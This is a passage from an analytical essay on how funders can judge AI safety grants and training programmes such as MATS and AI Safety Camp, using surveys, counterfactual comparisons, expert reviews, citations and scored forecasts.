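If all six grantees with very little information failed, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations. If all six did well, 17 did (74%). Sempere at first assumed that silence meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or just hard to find. (He puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money than to the share of the grants.)

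"Expected" is also an unreliable standard, since a grant can meet low expectations without achieving much. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grantees and gives the fund's reasons at the time, so a reviewer can check the results against reasons written without hindsight. Sempere still found the reasoning behind some grants opaque.

One of the clearest successes Sempere found was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But Miles already had a channel and about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made many of those videos anyway. Sempere also points out that the views matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure.

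Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were significantly more successful. But people who have been doing the work unpaid are also more likely to continue without a grant, so the success rate could be highest where the money makes the least difference. Their higher success rate alone is therefore not enough reason for a funder to favor applicants with a track record.

### How many researchers a camp produces

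AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers only because of the camp.

Arb surveyed people from all the camps, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four of them, or 17% of those who replied, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, that is only 1.6% of all participants.

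Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps, so that its results would not depend on who replied. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in related fields, which left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. It estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

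Even if Arb classified all eight correctly, the 95% confidence interval would still be about 4–15%. The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, as Arb acknowledges, so some of the eight might have started publishing that year anyway. However, Sam Holton, one of the assessment's two authors, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed and was surprised to find several clear examples.

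The organisers proposed a budget of $60,000–300,000 a year for about 100 participants, which would come to $6,000–60,000 for each of 5–10 new researchers. Arb used the middle of that range, $12,000–30,000, and compared it with $53,000 for a year of training on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The camp looks cheaper on these figures, but the two programmes take people at different stages, and Arb didn't try to judge how good the new researchers' work was.

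Arb was open about being paid by the camp. It was also open about the fact that one of the people who called the camp pivotal, Gavin Leech, had co-founded Arb. That would matter little in a survey of 500 people, but here he was one of four. (Another passage says five.)

### The alumni who didn't reply

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Seventy-two replied (46%), and 78% of those were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Because all or none of the other 54% could be doing alignment research, the true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (0.46 × 0.78) to 90% (0.36 + 0.54).

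Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. MATS's correction to the report gives a small example. The report's statistics included one person working on AI capabilities, or 1.4% of replies. Two more alumni in such jobs replied in September, too late to be counted. Adding only those two would raise the share to 4.1%, which MATS rightly says would be misleading, because other alumni also replied late. Still, the first replies alone would have given a more favorable picture of where alumni went.

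MATS's newest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is not much use for precise figures. It drew 123 replies, but MATS gives no response rate and warns that the people who chose to reply were mostly engaged and successful. The table in MATS's analysis shows 83–100% of respondents in each cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the takeaways give the figure as 50–80% or more. The takeaways also rank better connections and a stronger CV above new skills as benefits of the programme, although more respondents ticked skills than either of the others.

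When recruiting, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, but it doesn't say how it got this figure. Christopher Clay got the same figure for nine fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using more than 600 LinkedIn profiles, AI tools and quick judgements about who counted as working in AI safety. Clay calls the result directional rather than conclusive.

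The three estimates of about 80% may share a bias. Clay could only find alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and those who have gone back to unrelated work are less likely to mention it. Even so, it would be surprising if the true figure were close to 36%.

### What people think would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect record of where alumni went can't show what they would have done without the programme, so surveys often ask them to guess. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

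Combining those two answers hides a wide range of possible effects. Suppose that "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 75% chance. Then MATS caused about 16% of the publications if all of the 78% meant "possibly", and about 59% if they all meant "probably". Both estimates assume that people can guess well, but few of them will have thought much about the job they didn't take or the paper they would have written at home. They may also feel grateful to the people asking.

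Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would not exist without the programme. His guess deserves more trust than some, because a founder knows a good deal about how he met his colleagues and what else he was planning. Participants in AI Safety Camp also listed Apollo among the projects that grew out of contacts they had made there. Both programmes could have been essential, but a funder who gave each of them full credit would count Apollo twice.

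MATS also asked alumni whether they would have attended without any stipend, and 30% said yes. These alumni were evidently keen to do alignment research, and many would probably have found another way to do it.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, surveyed a little over 200 people whom it already considered likely to do valuable work on humanity's long-term future. It asked what had brought them to that work and helped them along. The big advantage over alumni surveys is that no programme chose the respondents, and they could compare many influences. A programme that none of them mentioned probably didn't matter much to them.

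The survey can't show that a popular influence made anyone promising, because that influence may have been just as common among less promising people. The funder's staff also knew some people much better than others, and probably knew best those who had come through programmes the funder was already paying for.

### How to read a 75% placement rate

Suppose a programme takes 100 people and 75 of them go on to work in AI safety. The best available estimate of how many would have done so anyway comes from similar applicants whom the programme rejected. The cost column below uses an invented price of $40,000 per place.

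| Similar rejected applicants who work in AI safety | Extra researchers per 100 places | Cost per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1 | $4 million |
| 50% | 25 | $160,000 |
| 15% | 60 | about $67,000 |

All three programmes could advertise the same 75% on their recruitment pages. The best is 60 times as cost-effective as the worst, but readers couldn't tell which is which from any alumni survey.

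The top row is a real possibility because programmes try to admit people who will succeed. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). If the selectors choose well, many of those 120 would have done well without MATS.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, adds a second condition in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). When a safety organisation hires one of the extra researchers, that adds to the field only if it wouldn't otherwise have hired somebody just as good. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, which is several times McAleese's 2025 estimate of everyone doing technical safety work. If the shortage is now of jobs or senior mentors, even the programme in the bottom row may mostly be changing who gets hired.

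A placement rate can also make a programme look worse than it is. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there anyway. If a programme brought 100 people into the field six months early, it would add 50 person-years of research, yet a comparison three years later might show no effect. In the 2024 alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Those are guesses too, but anyone with records of rejected applicants could check them by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to get a first job.

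### Following the people who were turned down

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship, and found none that had published a control group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two reported response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and none had said in advance which outcomes it would measure. She used AI to gather the information, then checked every figure against the live web pages.

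She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into these programmes. She recommends comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff, as economists have done with science grants, and pooling several programmes because each is small. The programmes already have most of what they would need for this, since they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Whether someone works at a safety organisation is usually public.

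A study of job placement would need a manageable number of people, because getting a job is a common outcome. The formula used for rare successes gives about 55 people per group to distinguish placement rates of 75% and 50%. To distinguish 75% from 65%, each group would need about 325 people, or nearly three MATS programmes at the current size.

Rejected applicants are a fair comparison only if they resemble the people who got in. MATS's own analysis suggests that those near the cutoff do. In three cohorts, everything MATS knew from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the people it admitted. Scores on a timed coding test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relation to those ratings. Coding skill may still matter, since mentors rated only people who got in, and anyone who got in with a poor score presumably had other strengths.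 But a selection process this noisy will often put equally good people on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Some rejected applicants also get similar training later. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. Many others presumably join a different fellowship. If a programme raises placement by 25 percentage points, and 40% of the rejected group later get the same benefit elsewhere, the comparison will show a difference of only 15 points. That figure is right for a funder deciding whether to close one programme among many, but much too low for deciding whether such programmes should exist at all.

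A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs training camps, raised a harder objection. The 15th-best and 16th-best applicants may be much alike, but the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison near the cutoff would not measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar objection that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change their lives the least. Either could be right, but her comparison would at least show whether more places are worth funding, which is what funders usually have to decide.

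Kidd doubted that an outside evaluator would do better than Coefficient Giving, which has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. He also didn't want to randomise admissions, because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest people. That is a good reason not to randomise, but it doesn't rule out looking up what happened to last year's rejected applicants. ML4Good said it would try to include rejected applicants in the study of its next cohort, and MATS said it was updating its impact analysis.

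### Asking experts to read the work

A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking experts to judge the research itself. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2016, when outside academics and its own technical advisers reviewed three recent papers from MIRI's work on agent foundations. The advisers also discussed the wider agenda.

Open Philanthropy compared the MIRI research it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It thought MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it could support. But some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well, and Open Philanthropy called its view of MIRI's progress especially tentative. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead. It decided to give something partly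 because MIRI had done good outside its technical research in ways that would have been hard to predict.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI had developed for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

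A funder can reasonably change its mind because of one review. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the research is very valuable, and that the reviewer would praise valuable research 60% of the time and other research 10% of the time. Praise raises the probability to 40%. But if the funder asks five such reviewers and hears only that at least one was enthusiastic, the probability rises to 21%, because there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five would praise other research. So a funder that relies on one glowing review should say how many people it asked.

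Open Philanthropy's other reason for the larger grant was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others. Because this reason had nothing to do with MIRI's results, the rise from $500,000 to $3.75 million is a poor measure of how much the research had improved.

Later events didn't settle who was right either, because MIRI's 2020 admission of failure was about a different line of work. The experts could check whether the theorems in the papers were correct, but knowing a lot of machine learning is only a limited help in judging whether those theorems would ever make an AI system safer. Carlsmith thinks people make this kind of conceptual judgement badly.

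### What papers and citations can measure

Counting publications requires much less judgement if everyone agrees on what counts as one. MATS reported that 75% of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension published results, whether as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Conferences accepted 57% of those, so counting only conference acceptances would lower the figure to about 43%. In the 2024 alumni survey, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

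In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from preprints and online forums. They used software to group the papers by the similarity of their text, and found a quickly growing field with five main clusters, ranging from the foundations of alignment to AI governance. They also trained a classifier that could find relevant papers they had missed. A newcomer could use the results to see which topics existed and who was working on them. But a cluster grows whenever more people write about its subject, even if they make no progress.

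In 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language technology to see how often people who work on AI safety write papers with people who work on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities.

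How striking the 80% is depends on the sizes of the two groups. If they were equal and people chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would stay within a group. If one group had 80% of the people, 68% would (0.8² + 0.2²). The concentration of links is more useful to a funder, because it means contact between the communities depends on a few people who could easily change jobs. Co-author counts can't show whether more joint papers would make AI safer.

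Citations are slightly more informative than publication counts, because they show that someone noticed the paper. But they depend heavily on how many people are writing about the subject. Suppose two papers on different topics are equally useful, and each is cited by one in five later papers on its topic. If 500 papers a year come out on one topic and 20 on the other, the first paper will get 100 citations a year and the second four. MIRI's secret research would have had almost no citations, however good it was.

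Citations also accumulate over time, so a programme's total can keep rising even after it stops admitting people. When recruiting for its ninth programme, MATS said it had helped more than 450 researchers, who had over 5,200 citations between them. It later reported more than 500 researchers and over 12,300 citations. MATS researchers had written many more papers by then, but some of the increase must have come from other people citing the old ones.

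MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses such data sensibly. It links 584 entries on alumni's papers and citations to their original applications to test whether selectors can predict who will publish, and it warns that publishing is a narrow outcome. Extending those records to rejected applicants would show whether MATS helps people publish more, but not whether the papers helped. The InstructGPT paper, for example, has thousands of citations, but Christiano and Habryka could agree on the exact number and still disagree about whether the work made AI safer.

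## Predictions made before the result is known

Christiano and Habryka would have less to argue about if each had written down in 2017 how much money he expected RLHF to make. A dated prediction stays the same after its author learns what happened, unlike a memory or a history pieced together from published papers. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, explain why such histories are unreliable. Papers rarely give the order of changes to an idea, only the researchers know why they made them, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Experiment logs can later show the order of the changes but not the reasons for them.

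A date doesn't help much if the prediction is vague. "Sparse autoencoders will turn out to be useful" could hardly fail, because somebody will find some use for them. A forecaster who wants to learn from the result also needs to give a probability and a rule for deciding whether the prediction came true.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that roughly 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. Suppose Maya and Felix forecast the same ten projects, and two succeed. Maya gives every project a 20% chance of success. She is perfectly calibrated, but a funder couldn't use her forecasts to choose between projects. Felix gives 60% to three projects, including the two that succeed, and 5% to the other seven.

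The Brier score shows the difference between them. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Maya gets (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10, or 0.16, and Felix gets about 0.07.

The rule also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, paid a randomly chosen forecaster $100 × (1 − (o − p)²) for a randomly chosen forecast, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect $79 for saying so and $70 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

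Rare successes also make it hard to tell good forecasters from poor ones. If 2% of projects succeed, a forecaster who always says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, close to the perfect score of 0. A colleague who can identify the hopeless half of the projects, and correctly gives those 0% and the rest 4%, scores 0.0192. A funder could use the colleague's forecasts to halve its spending without losing any successes, yet it would take about 1,500 finished projects to show that the two forecasters differ, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Forecasts are much easier to score when they are about more common events, such as the results of single experiments.

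### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper appeared later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) gives his verdict on each prediction, and Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists all ten with his probabilities.

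| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
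| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is active | 20% | No |
| Use an SAE to detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without examples | 15% | No |
| Train a model to cope with disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
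| Make edits that nobody had hand-picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because other interpretability papers had already done such things. For several of the others, he wanted to see SAEs compete with a simpler method.

He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20, or 0.26 points, and the seven misses subtracted 1 point, for a total of −0.74.

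There is a quicker way to get that number. If o is again 1 for a success and 0 for a miss, both halves of his rule equal o − p. Adding up all ten gives the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is the number of successes he expected. He expected 3.74 and got 3, so the total is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

### Scoring the forecaster and scoring the agenda

Casper's forecasts were very accurate. Every event he thought had a better than even chance happened, none of the others did, and his Brier score works out to 0.022. It helped that he chose the questions and that two of them had nearly certain answers.

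The −0.74 depends as much on Casper's expectations as on the paper. A pessimist who had expected two of the ten would have given the same paper +1. A well-calibrated forecaster's scores will average about zero for strong and weak agendas alike, because the forecaster will expect little from a weak one. The score measures surprise, so a funder can't use it to rank agendas without also knowing what the forecaster expected from each.

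The result wasn't very surprising, either. Even if Casper's probabilities were exactly right and the ten items were independent, there was a 33% chance that none of the seven harder ones would happen. The score also depended on his own rulings. One commenter asked whether the paper's experiments in steering the model counted as a practical task. Casper said they counted towards the item he had given an 80% chance, but not towards the harder ones, because the paper's edits were hand-picked and hadn't been properly compared with other methods. If he had allowed one more item, the score would have been +0.26.

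So the number only weakly supports his conclusion that Anthropic's interpretability work was starting to look like "safety washing", or research that does more for a company's image than for safety. His better argument was that the paper showed attractive examples instead of testing SAEs against simpler methods on a practical task.

Commenters raised several objections. One thought it was important to learn whether the method works on large models at all, which people could reasonably have doubted, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't run that experiment. Others defended the researchers against the charge of hype, noting that a venture capital firm had told governments that interpretability was solved, but Anthropic's own team had said clearly that it wasn't. Casper called this basically fair, though he thought sweeping claims in the paper had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another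 commenter thought the work was useful but that people systematically overrated it, which is a bad sign in a field that is supposed to look for subtle failures. Another argued that the research could fall short of Casper's expectations without being worthless, just as a company's shares can fall after a profitable year if investors expected more.

### What happened to the other seven

A user of the prediction-market site Manifold asked whether at least eight of the ten would have happened by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market's answer was no. Three had already happened, so that answer implies that at most four of the other seven followed within the year. This is weak evidence, because the person who ran the market presumed the answer and gave others a few days to object, without going through the list.

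The evidence on Casper's complaint about missing comparisons is better. In October 2024 traders gave a 63% chance that SAEs or a similar method would beat simpler ones on a practical task within a year, which Casper thought was too low. Five months later Google DeepMind's team reported that simple probes had beaten its SAEs at spotting harmful requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says he didn't learn much from his team's SAE work in the first half of 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was using features to inspect its own models. This is closer to what Casper had asked for, but an example of a feature becoming active at a suspicious moment doesn't compare features with other methods. None of this evidence settles the seven items individually.

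Casper made eight new predictions that October about the next SAE paper from any of the three big companies, with probabilities that added up to 1.65. A DeepMind researcher replied that a team with a good result on any one of the eight would probably publish it separately, so the total should be well below 1. Casper still thought 1.65 was reasonable, but promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well. The researcher advised predicting what would happen by a certain date, because the contents of the "next paper" depend on how a team happens to divide up its work, a problem that also affects the −0.74.

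### Betting on replications

Casper was one person judging one paper. Social scientists have tested group forecasts much more thoroughly by asking researchers to predict which published findings will replicate, meaning the effect shows up again when somebody repeats the study with new participants.

In a typical prediction market of this kind, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 0.7 tokens, the traders collectively think the finding has about a 70% chance of replicating. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. It counted a price of 0.5 or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate. By that standard, the markets were right 73% of the time and a simple survey of the same people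 was right 66% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Traders' average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Their predictions of failure were reliable, since more than 90% of the findings they expected to fail did. About a third of those they expected to succeed also failed, although some of the replications may have been too small to detect a real effect.

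It's less clear how much the traders knew that wasn't already in the paper. A p-value shows how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predictions based on that cutoff alone would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose opening prices were based on p-values. Those prices were right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the prices after trading.

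Later results are similar. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the Center for Open Science (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time. Those figures slightly overstate accuracy because they use whichever measure made each method look best. Three automated methods in the same programme did not predict replication consistently. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results for classic psychology findings, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data from 2021. Traders expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but 57% did.

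Most alignment experiments are new, so forecasters have no earlier p-value to look at. Viganola and colleagues tested forecasts of 22 new hypotheses about what makes groups innovate in an online game. Only six were supported, though the average market price implied that about 13 would be. The correlation between prices and results was 0.31, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 22 cases. The study had too few hypotheses and participants (39) to show that researchers can't predict new results, but their success at predicting replications is not good evidence that they can.

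### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

Funders mostly judge proposals, and reviewers of a proposal forecast its results even if they don't give a probability. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such judgements by having people carry out the proposals.

In an earlier study, Si and other colleagues collected research ideas from human experts and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea on a topic they knew. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas, but they weren't told which. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 expert reviewers judged, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

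| Score for effectiveness, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, before anyone tried the idea | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Judged from the results | 4.78 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas lost nearly two points on effectiveness, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. The AI ideas also fell further on novelty, excitement and overall quality, and chance would not easily explain any of the four differences. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. If you treat each of the 181 reviews as separate evidence, the human ideas score significantly higher on effectiveness. But several reviews of one project aren't independent, and if you count each project once, the final difference could be due to chance.

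Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. People working on AI ideas spent less time than those working on human ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers thought they had followed the original idea just as faithfully and written equally good code. Si and colleagues also checked every change to the plans to make sure nobody had replaced a bad method with a better one. Twenty-three of the 66 people who signed up never finished, but only one dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out.

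The result suggests that reading proposals is a poor way to pick projects. In most cases, an idea's score before the work had little to do with its score afterwards. Among the AI-generated ideas, the ones that reviewers found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them. Only six of the projects were about safety, and all were small experiments on language models, so the results may not apply to a two-year alignment grant. But reviewers seem unlikely to do better with a longer and vaguer project.

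Li and Chen found a milder version of the problem. They compared 26 research ideas that people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases. Some of those rewrites might have been better, but the judge had no way to know, and looking up related papers didn't help.

### Language models against human experts

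Language models can read far more papers than any reviewer, so they might forecast results better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method had done better on a set of benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

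Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 experts in language technology. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The trained model was right on 29 (64.4%), though with so few pairs, some of its lead may be luck. When the researchers counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, the experts' accuracy rose to 60%.

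A model could score well on this task just by learning that papers usually report a win for the newest method. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that their model was about equally accurate when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lower its accuracy much either. The model was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from Si's study, which it can't have seen in training.

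Wen and colleagues describe models without the special training as no better than guessing, which is a bit harsh. They asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Random guessing would have scored about 25% under that rule, and GPT-4.1 without the special training scored about 52%.

Even small models can learn to predict which research idea will do better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that picked the better idea 77.1% of the time on their own test. GPT-5, without such training, was right 61.1% of the time.

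### How far off the predictions are

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict the size of an idea's effect, rather than which of two ideas is better. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or recognising dog breeds, and ran them all. Five models then predicted each new score from the old score, the idea and the changed code. For 19 of the ideas, either a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, which left 269 to analyse.

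Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real results shared about half their variation. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, had 0.13. None of the models had special training for the task.

The models' accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A funder or researcher who has not tested a model on their own kind of problem can't know how accurate it will be. The test may also have been easier than real research, because half of the ideas came from prompts that asked for a worse score. A researcher choosing among ideas that are all meant to help will probably find their effects harder to tell apart.

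Bansal and colleagues say that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will do this, just as weather forecasters predict less rain than falls on the wettest days. A person using the forecasts needs to know how large the real change tends to be when the model predicts a change of 1. This is R² divided by the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted, which for the best model is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.8. The real changes therefore tended to be slightly smaller than the best model predicted.

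### Why half the variation gives 70% of the gain

An R² of 0.49 is more useful than it sounds if you only want to pick one idea from a long list. Bansal and colleagues point out that, under a simple Gaussian model, the top-ranked idea's gain over the average idea is on average √R² of the best idea's gain, or 70% here.

To see why, suppose that the real gains and the predictions are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation r, which is √R². If the prediction for an idea is x, its real gain will be rx on average. For example, if r is 0.7 and the prediction is 2, the expected gain is 1.4.

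Among n ideas, the highest prediction is m on average, where m is the average largest value in n random draws from a bell curve. The idea with the highest prediction therefore has a real gain of rm on average. Real gains follow the same curve, so the best idea has a gain of m on average. The average gain from choosing the idea with the highest prediction is r times the average gain from choosing the best idea.

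With ten ideas, m is about 1.54. Picking at random gives an average gain of 0, following Opus 5.5 gives 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08, and knowing the answer in advance gives 1.54. Following Kimi K3 would give 36% of the possible gain. This could matter a lot for automated researchers, which can think of experiments much faster than they can run them.

The bell curve is a doubtful assumption for the value of whole research agendas. If one idea is worth more than all the others together, most of the value depends on finding that one, and predictions that correlate well with results across ordinary ideas don't show that you will.

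### Records of earlier experiments

A model's forecasts improve a lot if it can see what happened in earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 records of experiments on training and running AI models. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of experiments it hadn't seen, with and without earlier records from the same project. The records raised the average score for ranking the experiments correctly from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

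Records from other projects helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different set of tests. They can also lead to wrong predictions. In one case, changes to a training algorithm had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple method that copies the results of similar experiments predicted an improvement. But the new project already used a version of that algorithm, and the change made things worse. The language model had predicted this correctly without seeing any records.

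Better forecasts also led to better choices. In a simulated research project limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same project and 11.6% larger with records from other projects. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on one set of experiments, and the worst model with records ranked the experiments better than the best model without them.

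This is a good reason to keep records of failed experiments. A research group that saves only its successes can't show a model or a new colleague what tends not to work. An experienced researcher's opinion is still useful, but a folder of 300 results that includes failures may be more useful, at least for the next experiment of the same kind.

### What forecasts leave out

All these tests used questions that could be answered within months, but the ones alignment funders care about most take much longer. If a funder asks today whether an agenda will have made AI safer by 2036, it can't learn who forecasts well until long after the grants end. It would also need an impractical number of answers, as the example with the 2% success rate showed.

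Short-term questions avoid the wait, but their answers may have little to do with the final value of the research. A forecaster in 2021 might have correctly predicted that people would prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that would not have helped decide whether RLHF was good for safety. Christiano and Habryka were still arguing about that after they had seen the result. An excellent record on questions about experiments shows that a forecaster understands experiments, but nobody has enough resolved forecasts about research agendas to tell whether such a forecaster can judge those too.

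Rewarding accurate forecasts could also change what people work on. If you are 99% sure how an experiment will turn out, your expected Brier score is about 0.01 (lower is better). If you think both outcomes are equally likely, the best you can expect is 0.25, but you would learn about 12 times as much on average, measured in bits. A researcher whose next grant depends on a good Brier score therefore has an incentive to run experiments whose results are already easy to predict. This would suit Wentworth's Bob, who steadily produces small results, much better than Alice.

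A funder can reduce this problem by comparing several people's forecasts on the same questions, so that nobody gains by choosing easy ones. It could also let people other than the researchers make the forecasts. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes a related proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, in which funders use prediction markets to encourage work on the questions they care about, without deciding in advance which research group to pay.

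If a grant funder funds only the projects that forecasters rate highly, it will never learn what the rejected ones would have achieved, so it can't identify forecasters who wrongly dismiss good ideas. The simplest remedy is to also fund a few low-ranked projects, chosen at random.

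## Natural experiments and lotteries in science funding

Some science funders already pick some of their projects at random, and a few have studied the effects. That work belongs to metascience, the scientific study of how people fund, review and organise research. *A year in metascience (2025)*, from the British government's small Metascience Unit, describes 23 projects that the unit is funding jointly with Open Philanthropy, which also supported MIRI's theoretical work.

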